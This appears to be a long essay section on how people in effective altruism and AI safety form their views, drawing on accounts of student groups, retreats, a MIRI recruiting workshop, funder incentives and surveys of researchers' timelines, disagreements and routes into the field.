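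Banerjee became president of the Columbia group soon afterwards. In the final week of a fellowship he led, he asked the five participants which problem they thought was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He urged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and he didn't follow up with the other three. If his attention decided who stayed, a class in which 40% favoured AI safety would have become a group in which everyone did, without anyone changing their mind.

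Banerjee thought something had probably gone wrong when two people with no background in AI chose it after a short course. One commenter replied that two out of five is weak evidence of groupthink, and that he should have checked whether they could explain their reasons in their own words. Another asked whether people also need a background in climate science before they can put climate change first. Banerjee had suggested that mainstream causes need less justification, which this commenter considered another kind of deference, to society at large.

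Banerjee also ran a retreat for new members from Columbia and three other universities. People got on well, but he convinced none of them to take EA seriously. His retreat didn't reproduce whatever effect the Californian one had on him. He came home feeling he had failed, even though he knew convincing them wasn't necessarily the goal. He doesn't mention anyone setting him a target, so organisers may chase conversions without one.

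### How a retreat might change someone's mind

Banerjee thinks retreats weaken people's usual defences against bad arguments. A newcomer in an unfamiliar place already feels exposed, and disagreeing with the organisers would draw more attention to her, so she keeps quiet. For five days, confident people make claims she can't assess. She could go to her room and read the counterarguments, but she would miss the conversations she came for, so in practice she has to trust the people around her.

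She can check their claims when she gets home, but by then she believes them much more strongly. Suppose she finds a criticism that should divide the odds that a claim is true by three. If she had read it before the retreat, when she thought the claim 10% likely, it would have lowered her estimate to about 4%. If she leaves the retreat thinking the claim 70% likely, the same criticism lowers her estimate only to about 44%. She weighs the criticism correctly in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what she absorbed at the retreat.

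Banerjee thinks the fellowship also filters people. It covered charity and animal welfare in the early weeks, and human extinction, longtermism and AI later. Those who found the later weeks convincing stayed, while those who preferred the early weeks may have concluded that EA had no place for them. Every highly engaged EA he knew had settled on AI safety, except some who were committed to animal welfare before they joined and some with a strong biology background, who went into pandemic prevention.

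Those exceptions were people who arrived with a firm commitment and kept it, while the rest adopted the group's. We would expect this if groups give people like Bob a commitment they lacked. But a biologist also has a good practical reason to work on pandemics, as a computer science student does to work on AI. Banerjee suspected that he was overestimating facilitators' influence, and that people mostly became highly engaged because they already saw the world much as EA does.

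He never claimed that AI safety was unimportant, and he seems to have returned to it. The MATS mentor profile *Dave Banerjee* describes a Columbia computer science graduate, presumably the same person, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where he studies how to prevent extreme concentrations of power. According to the IAPS staff page *Dave Banerjee*, he previously took part in SPAR and three other training programmes. If this is the same man, the field didn't lose him when he left his student group, and counting everyone who leaves such groups as a loss would overstate the damage.

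### MacAskill and others respond

The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of EA's founders, replied to Banerjee that he too had felt social pressure to hold certain beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. His biggest worry about his own views was that they might have been very different if he had ended up among different people. He thought it was hard for any group to both seek the truth and try to change the world, because someone who expects the world to end soon will see anyone who disagrees as useless at best.

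Local groups could make this worse, he added, because they want to succeed, and an organiser can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought deeply about the most pressing problems and reached their own conclusions.

MacAskill also said that EA's core researchers were often much less certain than "the vibe" suggested. Most of those at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, were sceptical that AI posed an existential risk. So a newcomer who deferred to what she heard at a retreat might have accepted a consensus that many of the movement's own experts didn't share.

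Several commenters had found senior people more demanding than Banerjee had. One said that experienced EAs in the San Francisco area had pressed them to explain why AI was worrying and to answer counterarguments. Another thought it was other students and group leaders who rewarded poor reasoning. One of Carla Zoe Cremer's readers had likewise suggested that deference was most common at the edge of the movement, where newcomers meet it.

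A student at another university told a story almost identical to Banerjee's. They had helped to restart an EA club but left because the others were unwilling to discuss criticisms of AI safety. They were fairly sure that lying about prioritising AI safety would get them funding, but wouldn't do it. An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of this. That group ran no introductory fellowship, paid nobody and helped students with projects such as a cheap air purifier. The organiser suggested "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" as a better title for Banerjee's account.

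Jessica McCurdy, who led the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), apologised to Banerjee, who had attended a CEA event. She wrote that her team's most common reason for turning down a new group was that its organisers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding them or the main arguments against them. This is some of the best evidence that funders don't simply reward agreement. It also implies that many would-be organisers, like Banerjee, had agreed before they understood.

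McCurdy thought retreats give people a rare chance to think about large questions and to meet someone who has acted on the answers. She didn't accept that they work mainly by weakening people's defences. She had often felt she didn't belong at her first retreats, but she was glad she had gone, and glad to go home to other friends who would argue with what she had heard.

MacAskill mainly suggested that AI safety should have a movement separate from EA. AI safety now has many groups of its own, but they use some of the same formats as EA groups. *Are we cooked?*, a participant's account of a 2026 workshop run by the AI safety groups at MIT and Harvard, says that such workshops take students who have shown an interest in reading groups and "calibrate their focus" by surrounding them with like-minded people. If Banerjee is right about retreats, moving students from an EA group to an AI safety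 group wouldn't solve the problem.

### People who stayed away

Banerjee joined quickly and later left. People who never join are harder to hear from, but Theo Hawking found some by talking to friends, and *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* includes their stories.

One woman went to an introductory talk and liked the idea enough that she still sometimes asks herself what an EA would do when she faces a big ethical question. She now has one of the careers that 80,000 Hours rates highest for direct impact. But she didn't join, because she got the impression that she couldn't be only partly involved.

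Another friend took an introductory fellowship at a different university, and Alice's first session appears to be a retelling of his, including the organisers' thanks. He now uses "too EA" to describe anything that appears to offer people a choice while steering them towards one answer.

A statistician who was thinking of becoming a trader freely told people that EA was a cult. As far as Hawking knew, he had never been to an EA event. The last friend Hawking describes worked on an EA cause and lived in a city with unusually many EAs, but had never come across an EA event in her area.

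Hawking was put off by an advertisement offering walks with a committee member to talk about EA and get career advice. It reminded Hawking of student religious groups. Some students then said confidently that EA wanted to trick people into signing away their future income, and Hawking gave up on the group. Older EAs, who never tried to persuade anyone, eventually changed Hawking's mind by being interesting to talk to. Hawking is fairly sure this would have happened sooner without the student group.

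Of these five people, only the one who took the fellowship left because nobody answered his argument. The others disliked the level of commitment, the reputation or the style, or never heard an invitation. Their stories are decent evidence that eager recruiting can lose capable people, but weaker evidence that it loses independent thinkers in particular. People can also reject a group out of deference. The statistician had apparently formed his opinion from what other people said, and the rumour about signing away income influenced Hawking in the same way.

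An organiser in Cambridge estimated that roughly 1% of the people who passed the EA table at a freshers' fair called EA a cult. Volunteers at an affiliated group's table just beyond it overheard about ten groups of three people saying so, out of 2,000 to 3,000 passers-by, though presumably others thought the same and said nothing. One reader wouldn't change much because of "a few sarcastic teenagers" and wanted to hear instead from capable people who shared EA's goals, had thought hard about them and had still decided not to join.

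A data scientist in her thirties came close to that description. After her partner told her about EA, she read about it for several weeks, then kept her distance for about three years. The focus on recruiting students seemed slightly predatory to her. She also worried about groupthink, because members had all read the same books and she couldn't see from outside what they disagreed about or whether they welcomed dissent. She finally signed up for an introductory course, largely because she trusted her partner's judgement and liked the other EAs she had met through him. That was a reasonable use of trust, since she was only deciding whether to take a closer look.

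Some of the people lost this way have good reason to stay away. Another commenter pointed out that when strangers give someone free books and tell her to change career, she may conclude that they are investing in her because they want a lot from her. The commenter thought this would be basically correct in EA's case.

### A workshop that was also a job interview

The AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops were part of the AI safety field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran them together. MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found, works on the dangers of advanced AI, and CFAR teaches techniques for clearer thinking. MIRI used the workshops partly to recruit staff, and Arthur Milchior describes attending one as an applicant in *AIRCS Workshop*.

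In February 2019, Milchior read a post in which Buck Shlegeris, who was recruiting for MIRI, urged software engineers in EA to apply. Milchior was a French researcher in logic and automata theory and had little idea what MIRI did. He told his first interviewer that he wasn't convinced its work was important. MIRI raised money by convincing people that its work was important, he said, so it had a strong incentive to be persuasive whether or not it was right. He assumed this would end his application, but MIRI gave him a technical interview and a well-paid two-day programming task, and flew him to California.

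MIRI spent a fair amount of money on a man who had told it at the start that he disagreed. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that recruiters want only people who agree.

The workshop lasted four days and had about 20 participants, who spent much of the time on CFAR's techniques and on "circling", a group exercise in noticing and describing one's feelings. Milchior mainly wanted to know why the staff were so worried about AI. He told them that even a 2% chance of AI destroying all life within a century would be reason enough for a hundred researchers to spend their careers on the problem. He then asked why they thought the chance was that high.

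One person answered that fewer than ten breakthroughs separated current systems from AI with general human abilities. This came from following the field closely, which Milchior hadn't done, so he couldn't assess it. Others said that progress was so fast that such AI was bound to arrive. He replied that fast progress needn't lead to any particular destination. After a long discussion, he realised that he was much more pessimistic than the staff about research in general, because he doubted that companies or universities would pay for slow, fundamental work. (Companies have since paid for a great deal of AI research, so he may have been wrong about this. Thinking independently doesn't guarantee being right.)

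Shlegeris gave a talk that compared the computing power of brains and computers, and asked the participants what was wrong with it. Milchior made a limited objection but withheld his real one, which was that technology works only when somebody has a plan and makes a precise effort, so enough computing power wouldn't produce anything by itself. He kept this to himself because he found it hard to put into words and it probably wouldn't have helped him get the job. In other sessions, participants practised CFAR's techniques on a personal problem. Milchior's biggest problem was that he needed a salary, and the instructor helping him with it might also have a say in whether he got one.

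One staff member told him that his questions showed he didn't really understand the risks. A few days after the workshop, MIRI turned him down.

Shlegeris replied that Milchior was very smart and a good programmer but had misinterpreted several people he quoted. Before the workshop, Shlegeris had guessed that Milchior didn't know enough about AI safety to fit in at MIRI straight away, but thought it was worth a gamble. At the workshop, he decided his guess was right. He agreed that assessing people at such an event was awkward and wished he knew how to do it better. Anna Salamon, who taught at the workshop, wrote that some participants found out there that AI safety didn't suit them, and that the organisers considered this a good outcome. She tried to have real conversations without worrying much about which way they would sway people.

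Milchior told MIRI in his first interview that he was unconvinced and that he had read little of its work, and either could be why he didn't get the job. An employer who says a candidate doesn't understand the risks could mean that he lacks knowledge or that he disagrees, and may not be able to tell the two apart. MATS's ranking test has the same weakness.

His silences are more informative. The workshop barely changed his opinion of the risk, so he didn't defer on that, but he voiced less disagreement than the staff had asked for. Some students in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments did something similar when they gave answers they knew were wrong. If other applicants also held back, the staff would have left overrating their own arguments.

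A commenter on Banerjee's post who had worked with CFAR said its ordinary workshops were deliberately intense because this made people more willing to change their minds. The commenter recognised the risk, but was impressed that staff used the intensity only to teach ways of thinking. Many of the staff were extremely worried about human extinction, yet the commenter never heard them apply the techniques to AI safety. AIRCS taught both the techniques and the case for worrying about AI in the same four days, so it lacked that safeguard. Its habit of asking participants what was wrong with each talk may have partly compensated, at least for people who weren't hoping for a job.

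### What one funder rewarded

Organisers' behaviour may depend on how they keep their own funding. Harri Besceli managed CEA's Community Building Grants, which paid people to run EA groups, from 2018 to 2021. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026), he writes that he judged these grants and decided whether to provide more money mainly by looking at case studies of group members who had landed a potentially impactful job.

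He now considers this a mistake. Organisers often gave members one-to-one career advice, and he expects they found it very hard to keep an open mind when a member's decision could affect the organiser's next grant. He would be wary of students going to a university careers adviser whose job depended on students entering particular careers. He doesn't know how much the policy changed organisers' behaviour. His impression is that funders still commonly judge groups this way, but he doesn't know that either.

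This is close to the funder pressure that James, of the Global Challenges Project, had asked people to tell him about in 2022, although Besceli counted jobs rather than highly engaged EAs. The difference matters because a case study of someone's new job needn't show how quickly she came to agree. But an organiser whose grant ends in December still has a reason to spend October with the student who is ready now. And a member who reasons her way to a career the funder doesn't recognise adds nothing to the grant application, however good her reasoning. So the policy would have favoured people who reached the expected conclusions, as Cremer feared, at least as much as people who reached them quickly.

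Like Cremer, Besceli thinks that people who share EA's principles but not its usual conclusions tend to drift away even without recruiting targets. He argues that recruiting speeds this up, because people who already agree are much easier to interest.

McCurdy, who by then led CEA's work on growth, replied that a question nobody acts on doesn't help anyone. She wrote that metrics let CEA see whether people are acting, though every metric has drawbacks and people may end up pursuing the number for its own sake. She asked for evidence of where CEA's work was harming the community.

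Several commenters thought Besceli had offered too little of it. Tristan Katz compared organisers to science teachers, who can explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet and encourage students both to question the explanation and to become climate scientists. He saw no problem with guiding people into AI safety in the same way. Another commenter asked whether EA's conclusions were as well established as what a biology teacher says about cells, and Katz conceded that economics or conservation biology might be a better comparison. This is probably the central disagreement, because how hard a teacher should push depends on the strength of the evidence, which newcomers are least able to judge.

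Arden Koehler, who has been involved in EA for a long time, agreed that EA felt less like an open question than it used to. She attributed this partly to shorter timelines for advanced AI, which leave less time for debate and make it more necessary to act while still very uncertain. She thought it was reasonable to be sad about this, but also reasonable for people who want to do good to respond to the time they have. Her explanation doesn't require deference, because people can cut a debate short based on their own estimate of how much time is left.

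An organiser of the EA group in Lund, Sweden, said the group had never focused narrowly on career changes, even if CEA might have preferred to fund that, and believed most local groups were similar. But the organiser agreed that truth-seeking was sometimes lacking. A standard EA argument for preventing extinction is that extinction would keep future generations from existing, which assumes that failing to create people is a loss. The organiser thought EAs rarely discussed this assumption, even though most were very unsure about it.

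David Denkenberger, another long-standing member, asked what Besceli was comparing EA with. In his experience, environmentalists deferred far more than EAs, academics significantly more, and people on LessWrong slightly less. A commenter with nine years in physics and materials science disagreed about academics. In his experience, they had to back their opinions with evidence, whereas he had seen EAs defer to bloggers with no expertise. Denkenberger then explained that he was counting deference to a group's orthodoxy as well as to its leaders. Under that definition, a physicist who demands evidence for every claim in a paper could still be deferring by never asking whether the field deserves its funding.

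### Who writes these accounts

People who feel misled by a retreat have more reason to write about it than people who enjoyed it. Suppose 1,000 students go to retreats, and 900 are glad they went while 100 feel misled. If one in 20 of the unhappy students writes a post, and one in 300 of the happy ones does, readers will see five complaints and three recommendations.

Someone who hopes for a grant or a job in a small field, however, has a reason to keep complaints private. Milchior admits that he would have felt less free to describe the workshop if MIRI had hired him, and that the rejection probably affected his account. Banerjee published his criticism when he was leaving, and said disillusionment and a sense of betrayal had made its tone more aggressive than he first intended. There are no accounts from people who had doubts but stayed, and who now depend on the field for a living.

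The accounts are also not independent of one another. Banerjee reread *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, among other criticisms, before he decided that he had been duped. He may have recognised his own experience in it, or reading it may have changed how he remembered the retreat. Counting Hawking and Banerjee as separate witnesses to the same filter could therefore be the same mistake Ines would make by counting one researcher's estimate three times.

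There is the least evidence about people who never attended. Hawking suggested offering pizza to students who had dropped out of an introductory fellowship if they would explain why they left. That might have reached the friend whose objections went unanswered, but not the statistician, who had made up his mind without attending anything.

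## Surveys, interviews and fieldwork on how people in AI safety form their views

Since 2022, researchers and funders have asked people in AI safety whose forecasts they use, where they disagree and how they entered the field. Most respondents were self-selected, like the people who write about retreats, but each survey at least used the same questions for everyone. Many respondents also worked on AI safety, so this evidence reflects the field more directly than stories from EA student groups do.

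### Whose AI timelines people borrowed

Daniel Kokotajlo, frustrated that EA members deferred to others on AI timelines, suggested a survey to find out whom they were deferring to. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Sam Clarke asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong to name the three sources they deferred to most, and 91 people replied. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that the most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, followed by a long list of others.

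The choice of source made a large difference. One respondent remembered Cotra's date as 2040 or 2050, while Kokotajlo expected advanced AI in five to seven years. (These are views from 2022, and few people in the field would give the same dates now.)

The list of names probably makes people's sources look more varied than they were. Clarke thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions, so someone who named all three may have been relying on a single model. Clarke also suspected that some of the less famous people on the list were deferring to the leaders.

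Respondents gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers. Clarke thought this was sensible because many of those researchers gave inconsistent answers and forecasting isn't part of their job. Gregory Lewis had made a similar complaint, that EA members dismissed outside experts and followed a few of their own.

Anyone who saw the forum post could take part, and Clarke doubted that the 91 respondents were typical even of forum users. More of them named themselves than Clarke expected, perhaps because "it's cool to say you have inside views". A reader pointed out that anonymity wouldn't solve this, because people may not like admitting even to themselves that they lack an inside view. One respondent later said they had probably been too eager to claim one, when they actually had confusion, some doubts about other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them.

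Clarke also didn't say how much thinking an answer needed before it counted as someone's own. Ines could have named herself after thinking about 2040 for five minutes. So the survey is better evidence about which outsiders people followed than about how many people had worked out a date themselves. The survey also suggests that these communities admire independence enough that some people pretend to have it.

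### What fellows and sceptics could explain

A researcher who had talked one to one with about 75 fellows at five AI safety and governance programmes (ERA, IAPS, GovAI, LASR and Pivotal) came away worried. Some of the talks were about careers or research and others were casual, but a number of them drifted towards very hard questions, such as how difficult it is to align AI. The researcher concluded that a large fraction of fellows couldn't do any of three things:

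- explain at least one threat model step by step
- predict what a leading alignment researcher would say about a new question
- write down their own threat model and notice where they were relying on other people

In this account, the typical fellow absorbs the prevailing views, picks a project and produces a paper.

The researcher's only estimate was "a large fraction", and the conversations followed no fixed list of questions. Most of the fellows worked on governance, and the researcher was less sure about technical people. The researcher also fitted the description, and admitted to perhaps projecting it onto others. Fellows who ask for career advice may be less sure of themselves than the rest. But the most confused fellows may have kept quiet, because it is embarrassing to win a place on a competitive AI risk programme and then say you don't know why AI is dangerous.

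A fellow who can't explain a threat model also isn't necessarily deferring. She may have checked the case for AI risk two years ago and forgotten the steps, just as many people once followed a proof of Pythagoras's theorem and couldn't reproduce it today. But she would have trouble noticing if new evidence undermined one of those steps, so in practice she is not much better off than someone who never checked.

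The researcher blamed the programmes more than the recruiting. Fellowships last 8 to 12 weeks, mentors usually want help with their own agendas, and employers can read a paper much more easily than they can see an improvement in someone's understanding. If that is right, slower recruiting would change little, because fellows who arrived with good questions would have no time to pursue them. The researcher conceded that people may build their best models by doing research, and that a programme that produced 30 deeply confused people and no papers would be worse.

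Nobody has asked matched groups of believers and sceptics the same questions, but Trötzmüller (2022), in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, interviewed 22 EAs who either doubted that AI could plausibly cause human extinction or thought EA overrated the problem. They said that AI lacked some essential ingredient of intelligence, that people would always supervise it, that chips were reaching their physical limits, or that a machine without a body couldn't do much harm. One was a translator who had heard for decades that machines were about to take over the work. Another said, four months before ChatGPT came out, that a computer wouldn't be able to answer a complex or nuanced question.

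Trötzmüller, who had spent about 150 hours studying AI safety and thought the risk was substantial, found only a few of the sceptics' arguments convincing. Some sceptics relied on points that others had already answered well, and had stopped thinking about the subject before they came across the answers. Philip Trammell's model, in which people stop following an argument at different rounds, would produce this pattern whether or not the believers were right. About 60% of the interviewees had spent 50 hours or less on AI safety, though a quarter worked professionally with AI or machine learning.

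About two-thirds of Trötzmüller's interviewees spent five hours a week or less on anything to do with EA. Carla Zoe Cremer would have expected members who reject a central conclusion to end up on the edge of the movement. But Trötzmüller found the interviewees through Reddit, Facebook and Slack, which may simply have reached more casual members. About 15% spent more than 20 hours a week on EA, so disbelief in AI risk didn't drive everyone out.

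### Fieldwork by outsiders

Shazeda Ahmed, a UCLA researcher on technology and politics, began studying the field with four colleagues in 2022, starting with the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that made many of that year's AI safety grants. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), examines how a community produces and spreads what it considers knowledge. It treats people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk as one community, and looks at career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

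The paper argues that each of these both builds the community and produces its knowledge. A prize competition, for example, attracts newcomers to the field and gets them to write about a question its sponsors chose.

In the podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, from Overthink, Ahmed says that 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and runs a job board organised by problem. A reader can therefore see which problems it ranks highest and find a job working on one of them in the same visit. Ahmed thinks this advice is dated because AI safety now has a great deal of money and is no longer neglected.

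People can post research on forums without peer review, and Ahmed found that a sense of urgency led them to build on one another's posts very quickly. A mistake could then spread before anyone checks it. But people give their reasons in their posts, and anyone can reply, which makes such a cascade less likely.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on Ahmed's study to say that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming an "epistemic monoculture". Scientists in every field use reputation to decide what to read, so the important question is whether AI safety researchers also use it to decide what to believe. The proposed code would make it easier for an outsider to find out whether they do, because it would require researchers to share their materials and document how others can check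 their claims.

Most of the people Ahmed interviewed struck her as very earnest, and not all of them believed in longtermism or called themselves effective altruists. Above all, they seemed to want a community where they could talk about these subjects and be taken seriously. They resemble the Unification Church members who had been looking for "something", but they could also be people who had already reached an unpopular view and were tired of being laughed at for it. Either kind of person would have a lot to lose by falling out with the group.

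Ahmed, a critic of the field, calls the release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt and thinks that people in AI safety take what suits them from philosophy. Insiders have biases too, so her views are no reason to ignore her. But her team studied how ideas spread and didn't measure how many people accept them without checking. She noticed that recruits often came from computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and had read the same handful of books. Shared reading alone doesn't show that they can't think for themselves, since physics students also read the same textbooks.

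Her more recent work is closer to that question. Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025) announced a talk where she would present early findings from interviews with people who work on aligning AI with human values.

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott studied how EA members use claims to scientific and technical expertise, with AI safety as one of three cases. They argue that such claims are central to how members justify their giving, and that members disagree about attempts to change who counts as an expert. Newcomers who follow Lewis's advice to defer to experts will therefore find that the community still disagrees about who the experts are.

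### How much researchers disagree

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more disagreement than he had expected. If most people in AI safety borrowed their views from the same few leaders, they should instead agree on most questions.

| Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI be much like today's language models? | 7 | 4 |
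| Is takeover by a misaligned AI a likely route to catastrophe? | 7 | 2 |
| Should the field push for regulation? | 7 | 2 |
| Is looking inside neural networks among the most promising research? | 6 | 2 |
| Should the field call for a pause in AI development? | 1 | 3 |

The numbers don't add up to 17 because the interviews didn't all cover the same topics, and McLean warns against assuming that the other interviewees took the opposite view.

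The disagreement partly results from his method. He looked for people with varied opinions and asked them to answer from their own model of the world rather than defer, so he was collecting something like independent impressions. Two researchers could give him different answers and still work on the same agenda. Everyone he spoke to also accepted, to some extent, that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and nobody from MIRI was available.

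When McLean asked what mistakes the field had made, four of the 17 interviewees said that people didn't think enough for themselves. Ole Jorgensen thought there were "probably lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, complained of "hero worship". Jamie Bernardi, who co-founded BlueDot Impact, worried that a field now influencing governments depended on so few people's judgement. Eight interviewees called the field too insular, mostly because it had neglected academia, the social sciences or people who work on AI's present harms. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, suspected that rationalists had deliberately kept it insular so that they could work only with people who saw things as they did.

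These people were describing their colleagues, and they may have been wrong about them. There is good evidence that alignment researchers misjudge one another.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, asking how far they agreed with various statements and then how far they thought the alignment community agreed. Most didn't expect human-level AI within five years, but they predicted that most of their colleagues did. They also predicted that their colleagues thought safety research was incompatible with work on making AI more capable, when most did not. They overestimated, by a factor of about two and a half, how often others would choose high intelligence as the single quality that made a person most effective.

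Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, where most members of a group hold one view but wrongly believe that most of the others hold another. This is dangerous for a newcomer who defers. If Ines had asked these researchers what the field thought in 2024, they would have told her that AI was coming sooner than most of them believed themselves. Will MacAskill had noticed a similar gap in EA.

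But the result also counts in the researchers' favour, because some of them must have held a view on timelines that they believed was unpopular. Those researchers weren't simply adopting what they thought was the majority opinion, though they might still have been following a smaller group, such as their own team.

The researchers were much better at predicting which research their colleagues found promising. Nearly everyone knew that testing models for dangerous behaviour and studying their inner workings were more popular than theoretical approaches. Yet the researchers also thought that existing agendas left much of the space of possible approaches uncovered. That resembles a field in which too many people have chosen Philip Kitcher's approach A. Conformity could explain this, but theoretical work may also be harder to do well, and a researcher can believe that someone should try it without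 being the right person to do it. Berg and his co-authors work for AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches, and they acknowledge their interest in finding that existing agendas leave gaps.

Alignment researchers scored higher on openness than the general population in the survey's personality questionnaire. In the Bern experiment on conformity, more open students were less likely to follow a wrong majority. This is only slight evidence against the idea that the field fills up with conformists, because open people may be more likely to volunteer for surveys, and a fairer comparison would be with other researchers of the same age.

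A group can misjudge itself if members with less fashionable views keep quiet. *“Prestige Tax”* (James-Hartree, 2026) is an appeal to junior staff at AI safety organisations to report what they held back from senior colleagues and why, but it gives no results yet. It cites a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin in which 85% of employees had kept important concerns from their bosses. That figure comes from interviews with only 40 people in ordinary companies and includes anyone who had done so even once. The same rate at AI safety organisations would be normal for a workplace, though an unspoken objection might do more harm there.

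*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) is another attempt, still under way, to compare leaders with everyone else. It put a set of disputed questions to 14 researchers and writers and then to forum users. A large gap between the two groups would suggest that forum users weren't just copying those 14, but close agreement wouldn't show who was following whom.

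### A survey of the field's leaders

In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting run by CEA, agreed to publish their survey answers. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100 was 25%. Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

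Respondents agreed much more about dates. They estimated when there would be an even chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, and the middle half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036. One commenter contrasted this with a 2023 survey of AI researchers in general, in which the middle half ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120. That survey was over two years older and covered the automation of all work, so progress in AI and the broader question explain some of the difference.

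Some of the agreement on dates probably also comes from selection. Another commenter noted that someone who expects such AI in 2090 has little reason to become a leader in AI safety, and wouldn't be at the meeting. The leaders could therefore agree on dates without having influenced one another. But they had also been selected for concern about the risk, and they still disagreed widely about its size. If they had copied one another, their estimates should have been closer, because people in the field discuss the number constantly. The range of estimates exaggerates the disagreement a little, since respondents had different ideas of what losing control would mean. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

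The strongest agreement was about priorities. Of the 59, 43 wanted to devote more resources to the danger that a small group will use AI to seize power permanently. One critic saw this as the product of an echo chamber. In the critic's view, the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them memos in which prominent members of the same circle promoted this priority, polled them, and then announced that the field's leaders agreed.

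The organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them, though the organiser didn't have full data on this. Comparing early answers with late ones would have helped to settle the question, but wouldn't have addressed the complaint about invitations. A third participant in the discussion listed five groups with distinct views on AI risk, including MIRI, academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause, and asked whether the sharpest critics from each had been invited. An attendee estimated that "~2.5" of the five were decently represented.

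If the critic is right, the meeting selected for particular conclusions, as Cremer had feared hiring would, and did so long after student recruitment had ended. A young researcher who reads that leaders agree therefore has reason to ask who chose those leaders.

### How people came in

The best figures on routes of entry come from Coefficient Giving, which in 2023 asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers. They worked on catastrophic risks, mainly from AI, or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of the team that funds recruiting and training, reports the influences that people listed in their top four without prompting:

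| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| EA Global and related conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| The Global Challenges Project | 2% |

Altogether, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. The survey was a reasonable way for the team to find out whether its grants had changed people's careers, but it is much less useful for judging whether intense recruiting favours deferential people. An answer such as "a university group" could mean two years of arguments over dinner or a retreat in the third week of term. The survey also left out everyone those groups had put off, although the author accepts that recruiting can alienate otherwise sympathetic people.

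The author speculates that workshops often lead people to take a career change seriously after following the subject online in a detached way. This matches Doug McAdam's finding that people with similar beliefs differed in whether they acted on them. Immersion doesn't always produce complete agreement. One person in the author's examples left a 2022 workshop convinced that AI safety was important but less convinced by theoretical alignment research.

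Only a minority of EA members in general seem to come in through intense recruiting. In a 2024 survey, about 31% of respondents had first heard of EA through active outreach, such as an advertisement, and another 24% through a book or article they had found themselves. Personal contacts were especially important for the most engaged members. These figures describe how people first heard of EA or got involved, so someone who found a book at 17 and went on a retreat at 19 would be counted under books.

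Older recruits get less attention, but *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to move into the field. These professionals could usefully be compared with students who decided to join the field at a weekend workshop, but the interviews were about hiring and career changes, and most interviewees had responded to an earlier article on the same subject.

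### The missing comparison

None of this work compares the judgement of people who entered through intense routes with that of people who entered through slow ones. Clarke asked about deference and Coefficient Giving asked about entry, but neither asked about both. Adding a few questions to either survey would have produced a first estimate of the difference, though only for people who had stayed in the field.

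Psychologists who study advice have a simple way to measure how far someone moves towards another person's view:

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

When Ines moved from 2035 to 2031 after hearing 2029, she moved four of the six years toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 67%. The weight ranges from 0% for someone who ignores the advice to 100% for someone who copies it.

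A student's score alone doesn't show whether she was right to move toward the advice. A better test would vary the reasons given with the advice. Suppose one student moves 70% of the way after a sound argument and 10% after a flawed one, while another moves 40% after each. Both have an average weight of 40%, but only the first can tell the arguments apart. Researchers could also ask for forecasts about events within the next year and check whether each student's changes brought her closer to the truth, which would avoid rewarding stubbornness.

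They would need to take these measurements before the first session could influence anyone. They could then randomly assign applicants to a weekend retreat or a course of several weeks with the same readings, and measure everyone again a year later, including those who left. If the retreat's recruits had worse scores at the start than the course's recruits, the retreat had filtered people. If their scores started the same and then got worse, the retreat or the field had changed them.

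The weaker the filter, the more people a study needs to detect it. In the invented campus, 10% of recruits were checkers after a weekend and 39% after three months. A study with about 30 recruits from each route would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. But Theo Hawking expected each group to filter only slightly. If the shares were 25% and 30%, the study would need about 1,250 recruits from each route for the same chance, and more if students from the same campus tend to resemble one another. For comparison, Kairos had about 180 workshop places in the second half of 2026.

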